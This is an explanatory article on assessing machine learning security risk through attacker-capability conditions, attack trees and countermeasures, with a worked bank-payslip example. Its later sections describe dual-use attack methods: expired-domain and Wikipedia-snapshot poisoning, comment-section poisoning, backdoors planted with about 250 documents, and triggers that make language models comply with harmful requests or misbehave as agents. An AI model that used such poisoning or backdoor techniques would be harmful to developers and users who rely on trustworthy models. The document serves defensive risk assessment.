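# Assessing the security risk of machine learning systems by what an attacker can do

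## What is an attacker-capability condition, and why assess risk by it?

Security risk assessment means working out how someone could deliberately damage or misuse a system, how likely that is and how much harm it would do, so that the system's owner knows what to protect first. Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, which exposes them to attacks that ordinary software does not face. One way to assess them is to look at what an attacker needs for each attack, such as a way to alter the training data, a channel for sending inputs, a view of the outputs or a copy of the model. An *attacker-capability condition* (a condition, for short) is something the attacker must be able to do, see or get for an attack to go ahead. An assessor lists the conditions, checks which of them hold for the system, and uses the results to work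 out which attacks are possible.

### Training, operation and four families of attack

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine the output for each input. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of attacks and defences, uses the example of a malware detector. The detector's developers collect programs already labelled malicious or benign. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference between the model's outputs and the labels. The developers then fix the parameters and run the model on new programs, a phase called inference. The life cycle in *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) also includes a phase of additional learning, in which operators retrain a deployed model on new data, which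 users may supply.

*Poisoning* means changing the training data, or a model that someone supplies for further training, so that the trained model misbehaves. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from live conversations in 2016. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, users fed it coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. A backdoor attack is a variant of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose.

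In *evasion*, the attacker leaves a trained model unchanged and crafts an input, called an adversarial example, that makes it give a wrong output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes in its taxonomy of attacks how researchers made a sign classifier misidentify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

*Model extraction* means using a model's answers to copy its behaviour or recover some of its parameters. In 2020 Microsoft's red team, staff who play the attacker, used queries to build a working copy of an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They then looked for inputs that the copy mishandled. According to CyberDefenders, they used those inputs to get the real model to approve requests it should have refused, an attack known as evasion.

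The fourth family is *leakage of training data*. In its simplest form, membership inference, an attacker who already has a record infers from the model's behaviour whether that record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, learning that a patient's record was in the training data reveals that patient's diagnosis.

### Why likelihood is the hard half of risk

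NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event such as an attack is and how much harm it would do. A system's owners can often roughly estimate the harm, since they know what the model decides and whose data went into it. Conventional computer security has a method for estimating likelihood called Factor Analysis of Information Risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the method as splitting risk into the frequency of attacks, the system's vulnerability to them and the size of the loss, then putting a probability distribution on each and combining them by simulation. The method needs initial numbers and assumes human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable.

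There is little data on attacks against machine learning. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found 11,497 cybersecurity incidents worldwide in the eighteen months to March 2025, and another that documented 89 real-world attack scenarios against machine learning. The two studies counted different things, so dividing one number by the other does not give the share of incidents that target machine learning. Many attacks also go unreported.

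MITRE ATLAS, run by the American non-profit MITRE, is the best-known public catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems. It held 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025), and CyberDefenders counted 57 in May 2026. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2024) said its new case studies drew on realistic red-team exercises as well as real attacks. Part of the rise may come from more diligent collecting, since *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that added more than 20 case studies and moved the catalogue to monthly releases.

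Incident counts also go out of date quickly. Check Point Research (2026) saw detections of longer malicious prompts rise roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. It links the rise to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a language model will later read. Check Point Research is part of a security vendor that sees only the traffic reaching its own products and sells defenses against such attacks. Even so, a rise of that size in two months would make most estimates based on the previous year's incidents inaccurate.

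Attackers and defenders keep adjusting to each other, so an attack success rate measured last year may not hold this year. NIST notes a history of machine learning defences that researchers tested against weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke. Data on real attacks is also incomplete. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims protect their reputations and can report only what they detected. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes these points about adaptation and reporting for attacks that people carry out with AI's help, but they also apply to attacks on models. Better testing only partly solves these problems. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls test environments close to the real world intractable.

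### What a condition contributes

Conditions get around part of this difficulty. The probability that an attack succeeds by one particular route is a product:

P(success) = P(the conditions hold) × P(someone tries, given that they hold) × P(the attempt works, given both)

Nobody has good data for the last two factors. The first is often a fact that the developers can look up, such as whether the public can send queries to the model. If a single needed condition is false, the product is zero and the attack cannot run by that route. If every condition is true, the attack is possible, but the assessor still does not know whether anyone will try it or whether it would work. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that attackers weigh costs against benefits. A model that is open to attack but controls nothing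 of value may therefore never attract an attacker.

Considering an attacker's access also helps distinguish one system from another, which considering the model's weaknesses often fails to do. Kawamoto and colleagues observe that no known learning algorithm produces models that behave correctly on all adversarial examples. An assessor who asks whether an image classifier is vulnerable to evasion will nearly always find that it is, which doesn't help decide which of ten classifiers to protect first. It is more useful to ask who can give the classifier an image, because the answer differs between a public website and a machine inside a locked factory.

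### Goal, knowledge and capability

Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be to learn something secret (a breach of confidentiality), to make the system give particular wrong outputs (a breach of integrity), or to make it useless to others (a breach of availability). Grosse and colleagues define knowledge as what the attacker knows or has access to, such as the training data or the model's parameters. Capability covers what the attacker can alter, and whether they can feed the model inputs and observe the results.

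Papernot and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network intrusion detector. An insider may have the model itself, while an eavesdropper sees only records of network traffic. Both might want to evade the same detector, but the insider is strictly more capable.

A condition can concern knowledge or capability, and an assessment should cover both. NIST lists six capabilities (control over training data, training labels, the model, inputs during operation, and source code, plus query access) and treats knowledge separately. It adds that access to data or parameters the attacker cannot change may still be crucial to a stronger attack. Goals are a worse starting point because an owner cannot check what an unknown attacker wants, and the same access can serve several goals. Query access alone can support extraction, membership inference, some evasion attacks, and attacks that exhaust the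 system's computing resources.

An attacker with *white-box access* has the model's parameters, while one with *black-box access* can only send the model inputs and possibly see its outputs. Usage varies, however. NIST uses "white-box" only for an attacker who knows everything, including the training data, and "gray-box" for one with partial knowledge. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has any inside information about the model.

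An early evasion technique, the fast gradient sign method, shows what the parameters are good for. It computes an adversarial example x* from an ordinary input x:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the cost function, which measures the model's error on input x with correct label y, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction to nudge each feature of the input, such as a pixel, to increase the error, and ε sets the size of the nudge. Papernot and colleagues report that, on a standard set of handwritten digits, a model with close to the best accuracy of its day misclassified 89.4% of the inputs this method produced. The formula contains θ, so an attacker without the target model's parameters cannot evaluate it for that model.

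A *surrogate model* is one that the attacker trains or obtains to stand in for the target while preparing an attack. Inputs that fool one model often fool another, a property called transferability, so an attacker can use white-box access to the surrogate to find an adversarial example and then deliver it to the target. Keeping the target's parameters secret prevents white-box attacks on the target itself, but it doesn't prevent attacks prepared on a surrogate.

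The table gives the main requirements of each attack, following Grosse and colleagues and NIST.

| Attack | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | To insert or alter training data or its labels, or to control the model's parameters |
| Backdoor | To poison the model, and later to submit an input that contains the pattern |
| Evasion, white-box | The model's parameters, and control over an input |
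| Evasion, black-box | Control over an input, and either a view of the outputs or a surrogate |
| Model extraction | To send inputs and see the outputs |
| Membership inference | A candidate record, and to send inputs and see the outputs |

### From a researcher's premise to an owner's answer

Researchers in this field have long written down what an attacker needs. They call the result a threat model, which states the goals and abilities of the attacker a system should withstand. An early taxonomy by Barreno and colleagues, summarised in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021), separated attacks that compromise the training data from attacks that work only on new inputs.

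In their survey, Papernot and colleagues used this division to rank attackers' capabilities. In the training phase, the weakest attacker can only read some of the training data, which may be enough to build a surrogate model. Stronger attackers can add new examples or modify existing ones. The strongest can tamper with the learning algorithm itself, which they call logic corruption and consider very hard to defend against. In the inference phase, the attacker can no longer change the model, so the ranking depends on information, from black-box access at the weakest to white-box access at the strongest. They then sort published attacks into a grid by the conditions each one required: whether the attacker had inside knowledge, could see the outputs, and controlled the input directly or only indirectly, such as by holding a printed picture up to a camera.

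In research, though, a threat model is a premise. An attacker with no limits can make a learning algorithm learn anything, so researchers have to set limits before they can prove or measure anything. Papernot and colleagues recount a classic result that a learner can keep its error down to ε only if the attacker manipulates a fraction β ≤ ε/(1+ε) of the training data. For an error of 10%, this comes to about 9% of the data. The theorem holds whether or not any real attacker has ever controlled that share of a training set.

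Researchers can ask a system's owner whether the same premise is true of that system. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what third parties could access. Outsiders could send inputs and see outputs in 32.8% of cases and had no access in 25.1%. They had the access needed for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases, or 34.6% if the attack did not require the model's parameters. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often "too generous with the attacker", and suggest that the small share of exposed systems may help to explain why people have found so few incidents. The figures measure access, not successful attacks. They are self-reported, and the survey excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so they are a weak guide to the applications that companies have since built on language models.

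Researchers and system owners also need to avoid different mistakes. A researcher can reasonably assume too strong an attacker, because a defence that survives the worst case should survive milder ones. An owner who does so for every system ends up with a list of every known attack and no priorities. An owner also risks wrongly answering "no" when asked whether an attacker could do something. In the survey, 10% of respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders took more than three quarters of it from public sources, where a stranger might already have tampered with it. The wording of the questions therefore matters a good deal, and in methods such as the one *ASRA-Q* proposes (Yajima, Inui and colleagues, 2023), specialists write the yes-or-no questions that developers answer.

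### Removing a condition or hardening against the attack

An owner who finds that a condition holds can try to *remove* it, that is, make it false, for example by closing public access to the model. The owner can instead *harden* the system, which leaves the condition true but makes the attack less likely to succeed or less harmful. In adversarial training, for example, developers add adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data so that the model handles similar inputs better. In the product above, removal sets the first factor to zero, while hardening reduces the third factor or the harm that follows.

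Where an owner can remove a condition, doing so is more reliable than hardening the model, because how well hardening works depends on how ingenious the attacker is. NIST notes that adversarial training, a form of hardening, also reduces accuracy. But many products need these conditions to work. A translation service, for example, has to accept text from strangers and show them the result. Since developers cannot rid the model of its weaknesses, Kawamoto and colleagues suggest using access control elsewhere in the system to restrict what reaches it. This can remove the condition for the general public while leaving it in place for staff and paying customers.

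Whether a measure removes a condition or only hardens the system can depend on how the assessor words the condition. If the condition is that an attacker "can send queries", a cap on queries only hardens the system. But the cap removes the condition that an attacker "can send 100,000 queries", at least until someone raises it or the attacker opens more accounts. Grosse and colleagues advise against basing a security assessment on settings that are so easy to change.

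## How do conditions become questions, a verdict and a list of countermeasures?

Most developers don't know enough about the attacks to word the conditions well, and an outside security specialist usually doesn't know enough about the system to check whether they hold. ASRA-Q, the method that Yajima and colleagues developed at Fujitsu and Waseda University, therefore divides the work between them. In the preparation phase, a specialist in machine learning security takes each known attack method, extracts its conditions, arranges them in an attack tree and writes yes/no questions to match. In the assessment phase, the system's developers answer the questions and see the results.

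An *attack tree* is a diagram with the attack at the top and the conditions it needs underneath. Conditions joined by AND must all hold, while those joined by OR need only one to hold. The developers' answers determine which conditions hold, and simple logic then gives the verdict, so the developers don't have to study the attack itself. Each tree describes an attack method rather than a particular system, so many development teams can use one specialist's work.

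However, the specialist has to make nearly all the security judgements during the preparation. If the specialist overlooks a way of carrying out an attack, the developers' answers cannot reveal it, and the developers may conclude that their system is safe from an attack that would work.

### Finding the conditions

A specialist can start from the catalogue of attacks in the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), a voluntary guideline from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). It covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. For each attack, the guideline's third edition lists when the attacker acts, who the attacker typically is and what they do. The table condenses that list. A pre-trained model is an already trained model that the system's developers train further.

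| Attack | When | Typical attackers | Typical means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Collecting and preparing data | Data providers, outsiders | Add malicious data to the training set |
| | Development | Outsiders | Alter the training set |
| | Operation | Users | Submit inputs that set off a backdoor |
| Model poisoning | Training and supplying a pre-trained model | Model providers, outsiders | Plant a backdoor in the model |
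| | Development | Outsiders | Supply a malicious training program, or alter the trained model |
| | Operation | Users | Submit inputs that set off a backdoor, or observe outputs that leak information |
| Evasion, white-box | After obtaining the model, then in operation | Users, providers of input data | Study the model, craft an input and submit it |
| Evasion, gray-box or black-box | Operation | Users, providers of input data | Submit or alter inputs and observe outputs |
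| Model extraction | Operation | Users | Submit inputs and observe outputs |
| Leakage of training data, white-box | After obtaining the model | Outsiders | Study the model's inputs, outputs and internals |
| Leakage of training data, gray-box or black-box | Operation | Users | Submit inputs and observe outputs |

Each row contains most of the information needed to write a question. The question is whether the typical attacker has access to the means of attack, and the timing shows which team can answer it. For model extraction, this gives two questions for the people who run the service: can users submit inputs, and can they see the outputs?

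The timing also keeps an assessor from stopping too early. A backdoor attack, for example, appears under both data collection and operation, so the assessor has to ask about both. The attacker doesn't need an account, because AIST's list includes people who provide the data the system processes. If a bank's staff scan customers' letters and run a classifier on them, the customers control its input without using the system.

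Some conditions need a small tree of their own. For example, AIST says an attacker can have the model's parameters either because the system uses a publicly available model or because the attacker has already stolen them. Theft requires a weakness in the development software or the running system, so the staff responsible for conventional security have to answer the question about theft.

The fourth edition, AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (December 2023, in Japanese), reorganised this material. It begins with the assets: the source of the training data, the dataset, any pre-trained model, the training software and the finished model. The assessor lists everyone who handles each asset and treats them all as possible attackers, so a company that supplies training data counts as a possible poisoner. The table in this edition also names the assets through which each attack enters.

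AIST also changed the list of attacks. It added sponge attacks, in which an input makes the model waste computing power, and a separate entry for inputs that exploit an already poisoned model. Data poisoning now includes tampering with validation and test data, which developers use to tune and check a model. For foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, AIST warns of prompt injection and of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's filters, in the fourth edition but leaves the full analysis to a later one. A specialist who builds trees from this catalogue will therefore cover an image classifier far better than a chatbot.

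A summary table can also omit a route that the full text describes. The third edition's row for black-box evasion mentions observing outputs, so readers might conclude that an attacker who can't see them can do nothing. The fourth edition adds that the attacker can instead prepare the input on a surrogate model trained on a similar dataset. A tree without this route would wrongly rate a system that hides its outputs as safe.

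### Writing the questions

The following example is invented. A bank asks loan applicants to upload payslips, and a classifier labels each payslip genuine or forged. A fraudster wants a forged payslip to pass. The specialist's tree for evasion is

Evasion = I AND (M OR (Q AND L) OR D)

The fraudster must always be able to submit a document (I). To find out how to alter it, the fraudster also needs a copy of the model (M), the ability to query the model repeatedly and see its decisions (Q AND L), or data similar to the bank's training data (D), which would be enough to train a surrogate. The specialist writes one question for each condition, and the bank's developers answer them.

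| Condition | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| I | Can anyone outside the bank submit a document that the classifier will check? | Yes. Every applicant does |
| M | Could anyone outside the bank have a copy of the model? | No |
| Q | Can one person submit hundreds of documents? | Don't know. Another team runs the upload page |
| L | Does the person who submitted a document learn whether it passed? | Yes. The bank has to tell applicants |
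| D | Could an outsider collect documents like those in the training set? | Yes. Sample payslips are easy to find online |

A good question is about something the developers know or can look up. "Is the classifier vulnerable to transferred adversarial examples?" is a poor question because answering it would take expertise that the developers lack. The question for D covers the same route, but answering it takes only some knowledge of payslips. *A New Approach for Machine Learning Security Risk Assessment* (Yajima, Inui and colleagues, 2022), which presents the first version of the method, likewise limits its questions to the system's specification.

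It also helps if "yes" always means that the condition holds. If the question for Q were "Do you limit the number of uploads?", "yes" would mean that Q does not hold, and a developer working quickly through a list might answer it the wrong way round. The specialist should also put a figure that suits the attack in the question for Q, because "many documents" would mean different things to different developers.

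The same answers can feed several trees. Extracting the bank's model would take repeated queries and a view of the decisions, so the tree for model extraction is simply

Extraction = Q AND L

and the developers have no further questions to answer for it.

### Computing the verdict

Multiplying out the brackets in the evasion tree gives three routes to the attack:

I AND M  
I AND Q AND L  
I AND D

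The developers answered yes to both I and D, so evasion is possible whatever the answer to Q is. The bank now needs to know how to block the attack.

A *cut set* is a set of conditions that blocks every route if the owner makes all of them false. (Engineers who analyse equipment failures often use the term the other way round, for a set of events that together cause the failure.) To find the cut sets, the assessor writes down what it means for the attack to be impossible, using NOT for a false condition:

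NOT I OR (NOT M AND (NOT Q OR NOT L) AND NOT D)

This is the original tree with every AND and OR swapped and every condition negated. Multiplying it out gives

NOT I  
OR (NOT M AND NOT Q AND NOT D)  
OR (NOT M AND NOT L AND NOT D)

so the cut sets are {I}, {M, Q, D} and {M, L, D}. They are minimal, meaning that each stops working if the bank leaves out any of its members. If the bank made M and Q false but not D, for instance, the fraudster could still train a surrogate on similar payslips.

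Condition I appears in every route, so it forms a cut set by itself. Five yes/no questions allow 32 sets of answers, and 19 of them make evasion impossible. In 16 of those 19, the answer to I is no.

The bank then checks which conditions it can remove. It cannot remove I, because applicants must upload documents, and this rules out the cut set {I}. The other two cut sets both contain D, which the bank cannot remove because similar payslips are public. The second of these also contains L, which the bank cannot remove because it has to tell applicants its decision. Since the bank cannot remove every condition in any cut set, it cannot make this attack impossible that way and must harden the system.

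Partial removal can still be worthwhile. Keeping the model secret and capping uploads would close two of the three routes and leave the fraudster with only the surrogate trained on similar data. How much protection that gives depends on how often payslips altered to fool the surrogate also fool the bank's classifier, which the tree does not show.

The result would be different if the classifier checked a form that only the bank issues and no outsider could collect examples of it. D would then be false. M is already false, and a cap on uploads would make Q false too, completing the cut set {M, Q, D}. The bank could then block evasion without changing the classifier, as long as all three conditions stayed false.

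### When the answer is "don't know"

If a form accepts only yes or no, an unsure developer has to guess. Adding an "unknown" option avoids this but requires a rule for handling unknown answers. The most careful rule is to compute each tree twice, once with every unknown set to yes and once with every unknown set to no. In a tree that contains only AND and OR, giving the attacker one more condition can never make the attack harder, so the two results bound how hard the attack could be.

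If the two results agree, the missing answer doesn't affect the verdict. For example, D keeps evasion possible at the bank with or without Q. If the results disagree, someone has to find the missing answer. Extraction is possible if applicants can submit hundreds of documents but not otherwise, so the developers should ask the team that runs the upload page.

Until they have the answer, they should assume it is yes, because some unnecessary protection is better than an open route that nobody is watching. For the same reason, they should count a condition as removed only after somebody has confirmed that it is false. But someone must be responsible for checking each provisional yes by a deadline, or they will keep judging nearly every attack possible.

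The developers can look up some answers, such as an upload limit, but they can't prove that no outsider has a copy of the model. If they answer "no" to M, they mean only that they know of no copy, so they should base that answer on something a colleague could check, such as where the bank stores the parameters, who can read them, and whether a supplier has sold the same model to anyone else. For D, it is safer to presume "yes" unless the data come from a process that only the bank runs, because nobody can search every place where an attacker might find similar data.

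A group of related unknowns can itself be a finding. If nobody in the company knows where the training data came from, the owner has a problem to fix before it is worth computing the tree for data poisoning.

Some methods use graded answers instead of yes or no. *FRAME* (2025), a questionnaire for system owners without attack expertise, asks to what degree a condition holds.

### From verdict to countermeasures

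Once the trees show which attacks are possible, the owner can look up measures against each one in the fourth edition of the AIST guideline, which lists them by attack. *A Taxonomy of Security Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of AI Systems*, the abstract of a talk that draws on that guideline, describes collecting such measures through an extensive review of recent literature and sorting them by the asset they protect. The table below sorts AIST's main measures by whether they can make a condition false or only harden the system.

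| Attack | Can make a condition false | Harden the system |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Check the dataset's authenticity, its provider and the collection process; secure the development environment | Remove outliers; add varied data; use training methods that tolerate some poisoned data |
| Model poisoning | Check the pre-trained model's authenticity, its provider and its training process; secure the development and operating environments | Remove parts of the network and retrain it; combine several models |
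| Model extraction | Restrict inputs | Detect suspicious series of queries; withhold or round confidence scores; combine several models |
| Evasion | Restrict who can submit inputs, and how often | Adversarial training; detect adversarial examples; combine several models |
| Sponge attack | None listed | Monitor and cap the use of energy and other resources |
| Leakage of training data | Keep sensitive records out of the training set | Use privacy-preserving training methods |

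Several entries in the middle column remove a condition only if the owner carries them out thoroughly. Checking a data provider's reputation, for instance, lowers the chance of poisoned data but doesn't rule it out. AIST notes that operators often cannot keep malicious data out of a system that learns directly from outside inputs while in operation.

Owners need not adopt everything on the list. For example, AIST says that a model whose training data contain nothing sensitive needs no protection against leakage of those data. AIST also describes the limits of several measures. Detectors miss many adversarial examples, so it recommends detectors only as a supplement. Rounding or hiding confidence scores often does little to stop extraction. Combining several models can fail because adversarial examples can transfer between them. AIST considers evasion hard to prevent as long as anyone can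 submit inputs without restriction, which matches the verdict on the bank.

A measure against one attack can make another easier. AIST warns that adversarial training can increase the risk of membership inference. The bank trained its classifier on payslips, some from real customers, so it should recheck its leakage result before adopting adversarial training. This is a good reason to recompute every tree after choosing countermeasures, not just the tree that prompted the choice.

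AIST also sorts the weaknesses that its measures address into four kinds: failing to check whether data and suppliers are trustworthy, failing to prevent or weaken attacks, failing to use detection techniques to assess risk, and failing to limit the damage. Limiting the damage is easy to forget when the assessment has concentrated on what an attacker can do, but it gives the bank some of its best options.

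Suppose the bank decides to confirm the salary with the employer before it approves any large loan. The classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before, but fooling it is no longer enough. For large loans, the tree for the fraud as a whole becomes

Fraud = Evasion AND C

where C means that the fraudster can also get a false confirmation past the bank. The bank has added a condition to the attack instead of removing one, and {C} is a new cut set. If the bank gets the employer's telephone number from an independent register and not from the payslip, it makes C much harder to meet. The bank's list of countermeasures would then be to keep the model secret, cap uploads, give applicants the decision but no score, train the classifier on altered payslips if the leakage risk allows it, and confirm salaries for large loans.

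Other engineers have used trees to choose defences in much the same way. Xiong and colleagues matched the attacks in their trees to available defences and placed them along the whole pipeline, from data to deployed model. Their design is for a generic machine learning system, so it gives an owner options, but the owner still has to find out which conditions hold in a real product. AIST likewise tells developers to look for threats specific to their own system rather than rely on its lists alone.

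The machine learning engineering study group of the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology has tried to make this step easier. It issued a security guideline for machine learning systems in June 2022. AIST notes that the group proposed a simple analysis tool for developers, and cites the group's work as an example of risk analysis that drew on an earlier edition of AIST's own guideline.

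### What happened when developers tried it

Yajima and colleagues presented the 2022 version as a conference poster and reported that it worked correctly in a trial. For ASRA-Q, they asked developers to try the framework on machine learning systems of their own choice. The developers found some vulnerabilities and commented favourably in a questionnaire.

This is encouraging evidence that people without security training can answer the questions and learn something from the results, which matters most to the method. But it doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the questions missed. To measure that, a specialist would have to assess the same systems independently and compare the two lists. Favourable comments are even weaker evidence, because developers may like a quick, clear questionnaire even if its trees are incomplete.

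ASRA-Q covers which attacks are possible, but an owner also needs to know what kind of damage they would do, and how much. *On the Risk Assessment Method against ML-specific Attacks for ML system developers* (Yajima, Inui and colleagues, 2023) added a damage assessment that developers can carry out without security expertise while planning and designing a system. In a trial, several assessors reached almost the same results in a short time.

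This kind of consistency is useful because an owner can't compare two systems if the result depends on who filled in the form. But it doesn't guarantee accuracy, since assessors who follow the same instructions will tend to agree even where the instructions are wrong. A later extension, *Toward a Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence System Considering Security, Ethics, and Quality* (Yajima, Shiga and Onodera, 2024), proposes assessing security risks together with ethical and quality risks and working out which to deal with first.

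### Keeping the trees up to date

*Towards Automating the Construction & Maintenance of Attack Trees* (2014) reports that attack trees helped with risk assessment on Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation programme, but were tedious and error-prone to build and maintain. The paper proposes generating the skeleton of each tree from documents that a large project already has, such as its architecture description and existing risk assessment.

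ASRA-Q also saves effort by reusing one set of trees for many systems, but an error in a shared tree affects every system assessed with it. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi, 2023) separates the machine learning steps of an attack from the conventional ones. This should make the trees easier to maintain, since different specialists can revise the parts they know.

Suppose the specialist at the bank had drawn up the evasion tree without the similar-data route:

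Evasion = I AND (M OR (Q AND L))

With the model secret, a cap on uploads would have made this version false, and the bank would have recorded evasion as impossible. Adding D to the tree reverses that verdict even though nothing at the bank has changed. A company that revises a tree therefore has to recompute its old assessments, and sometimes has to ask developers a new question. It can recompute them only if it has kept the developers' earlier answers, not just the verdicts.

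Changes to the system are the other reason to repeat an assessment. AIST notes that the recommended practice in information security is to assess risk when developers define the requirements, complete the external specification and verify the design. For machine learning, it advises finishing the specification-stage assessment before detailed work on the model's quality begins, because security measures can conflict with other goals and force a redesign. Developers who reuse a component in a new product should assess it again there. AIST also recommends reviewing all countermeasures at least once a year, starting with the most important ones. It warns that an assessment too large for the team to carry out is likely to become a formality.

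## What can an attacker do who can influence training?

An attack tree for poisoning needs a condition about training, but "the attacker can influence training" is too vague to ask developers about. It covers at least four situations, and different people in a company would know about each.

| What the attacker can do | Who might manage it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Add records to a source that developers will collect | Anyone who can post on a website or edit a wiki | Data poisoning, usually in small amounts |
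| Change stored data or labels | Employees, labelling contractors, intruders | Data poisoning of chosen records |
| Supply a pre-trained model | Vendors, anyone who publishes models | Model poisoning, typically a backdoor |
| Feed a system that keeps learning | Its users | Data poisoning while the system runs |

Any one of these conditions is enough for some kind of poisoning, so they are joined by OR. Text that a model only reads while operating is a different condition because it doesn't change the model.

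The supplier of a model has the most freedom. Researchers usually test backdoors with 5% or less of the training data poisoned, because an outsider has to hide the poison from whoever builds the model. As *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a malicious builder has nobody to hide it from and can poison all of the data. A defence that works against strangers on the web may therefore fail against a supplier. (A public base model also helps attackers prepare evasion, even if nobody has tampered with it.)

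Users of a system that keeps learning may influence it through their ratings as well as their messages. Many language models learn from pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better and the other as worse. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes swapping these marks whenever a trigger phrase appears. In the paper's experiments, poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests made it comply with over 90% of such requests when the trigger was present. The experiments used fixed datasets, so they only suggest what users of a live system could do.

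### General, targeted and backdoor poisoning

General poisoning makes a model worse overall, for example by mislabeling many training examples. Targeted poisoning changes the output only for particular inputs. A backdoor is set off by a pattern called a trigger, which can work on many different inputs.

An ordinary accuracy test can reveal general poisoning but often misses a backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports backdoors in simple classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing. The triggers worked on 96.7% to 100% of test images, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

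It's easy to assume that the attacker has to deliver a backdoor's trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. One of their triggers was any file path containing the name "anthropic". A computer at that company could easily have such a path, so the victim's own request would set off the attack. The tree should therefore be

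Backdoor = P AND (S OR N)

where P means that the attacker can poison the model, S that the attacker can supply the trigger later, and N that the trigger can turn up by itself. If the specialist leaves out N, a system that accepts no input from outsiders will wrongly appear safe.

### Getting poison into web data

For years, researchers studied the effects of altering training data on the assumption that an attacker could do it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether that assumption was realistic. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the domains have expired since the list was made, and anyone who buys one controls what later developers download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought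 control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, for $60.

They also trained a model with 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of that dataset, and it misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. The attacker in this scenario cannot change the captions, so preventing outsiders from changing labels does not rule out poisoning.

Their second attack used Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its articles for others to download. The snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before the process reaches it. Editors may remove the vandalism within the hour, but it stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this attack could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, ignoring obstacles such as bans and limits on editing. They also checked two datasets for signs that someone had already used the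 expired-domain attack and found none.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a more ordinary route, the comment sections of websites. They broke it into a chain of conditions and measured each one on a public archive of web pages. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages, software for extracting text kept 71.9% of the comments they simulated, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to discard poor text:

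0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

To get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try posting on nearly 200,000, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. They didn't post anything on real sites, so the true number could be higher because of spam protection. Online advertisements also let outsiders place text on other people's pages, but they don't work for this attack because their content doesn't appear in the extracted text. An assessor who asked only whether outsiders can place text on a page would miss this difference.

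### How few documents are enough

Developers first pretrain language models on a huge general collection of text, then fine-tune them on smaller datasets to teach them particular behaviour. Most experiments on attacks on pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

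The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which made 72 models. Each poisoned document was the start of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

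The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured the change in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and the increase for the poisoned models exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

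Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

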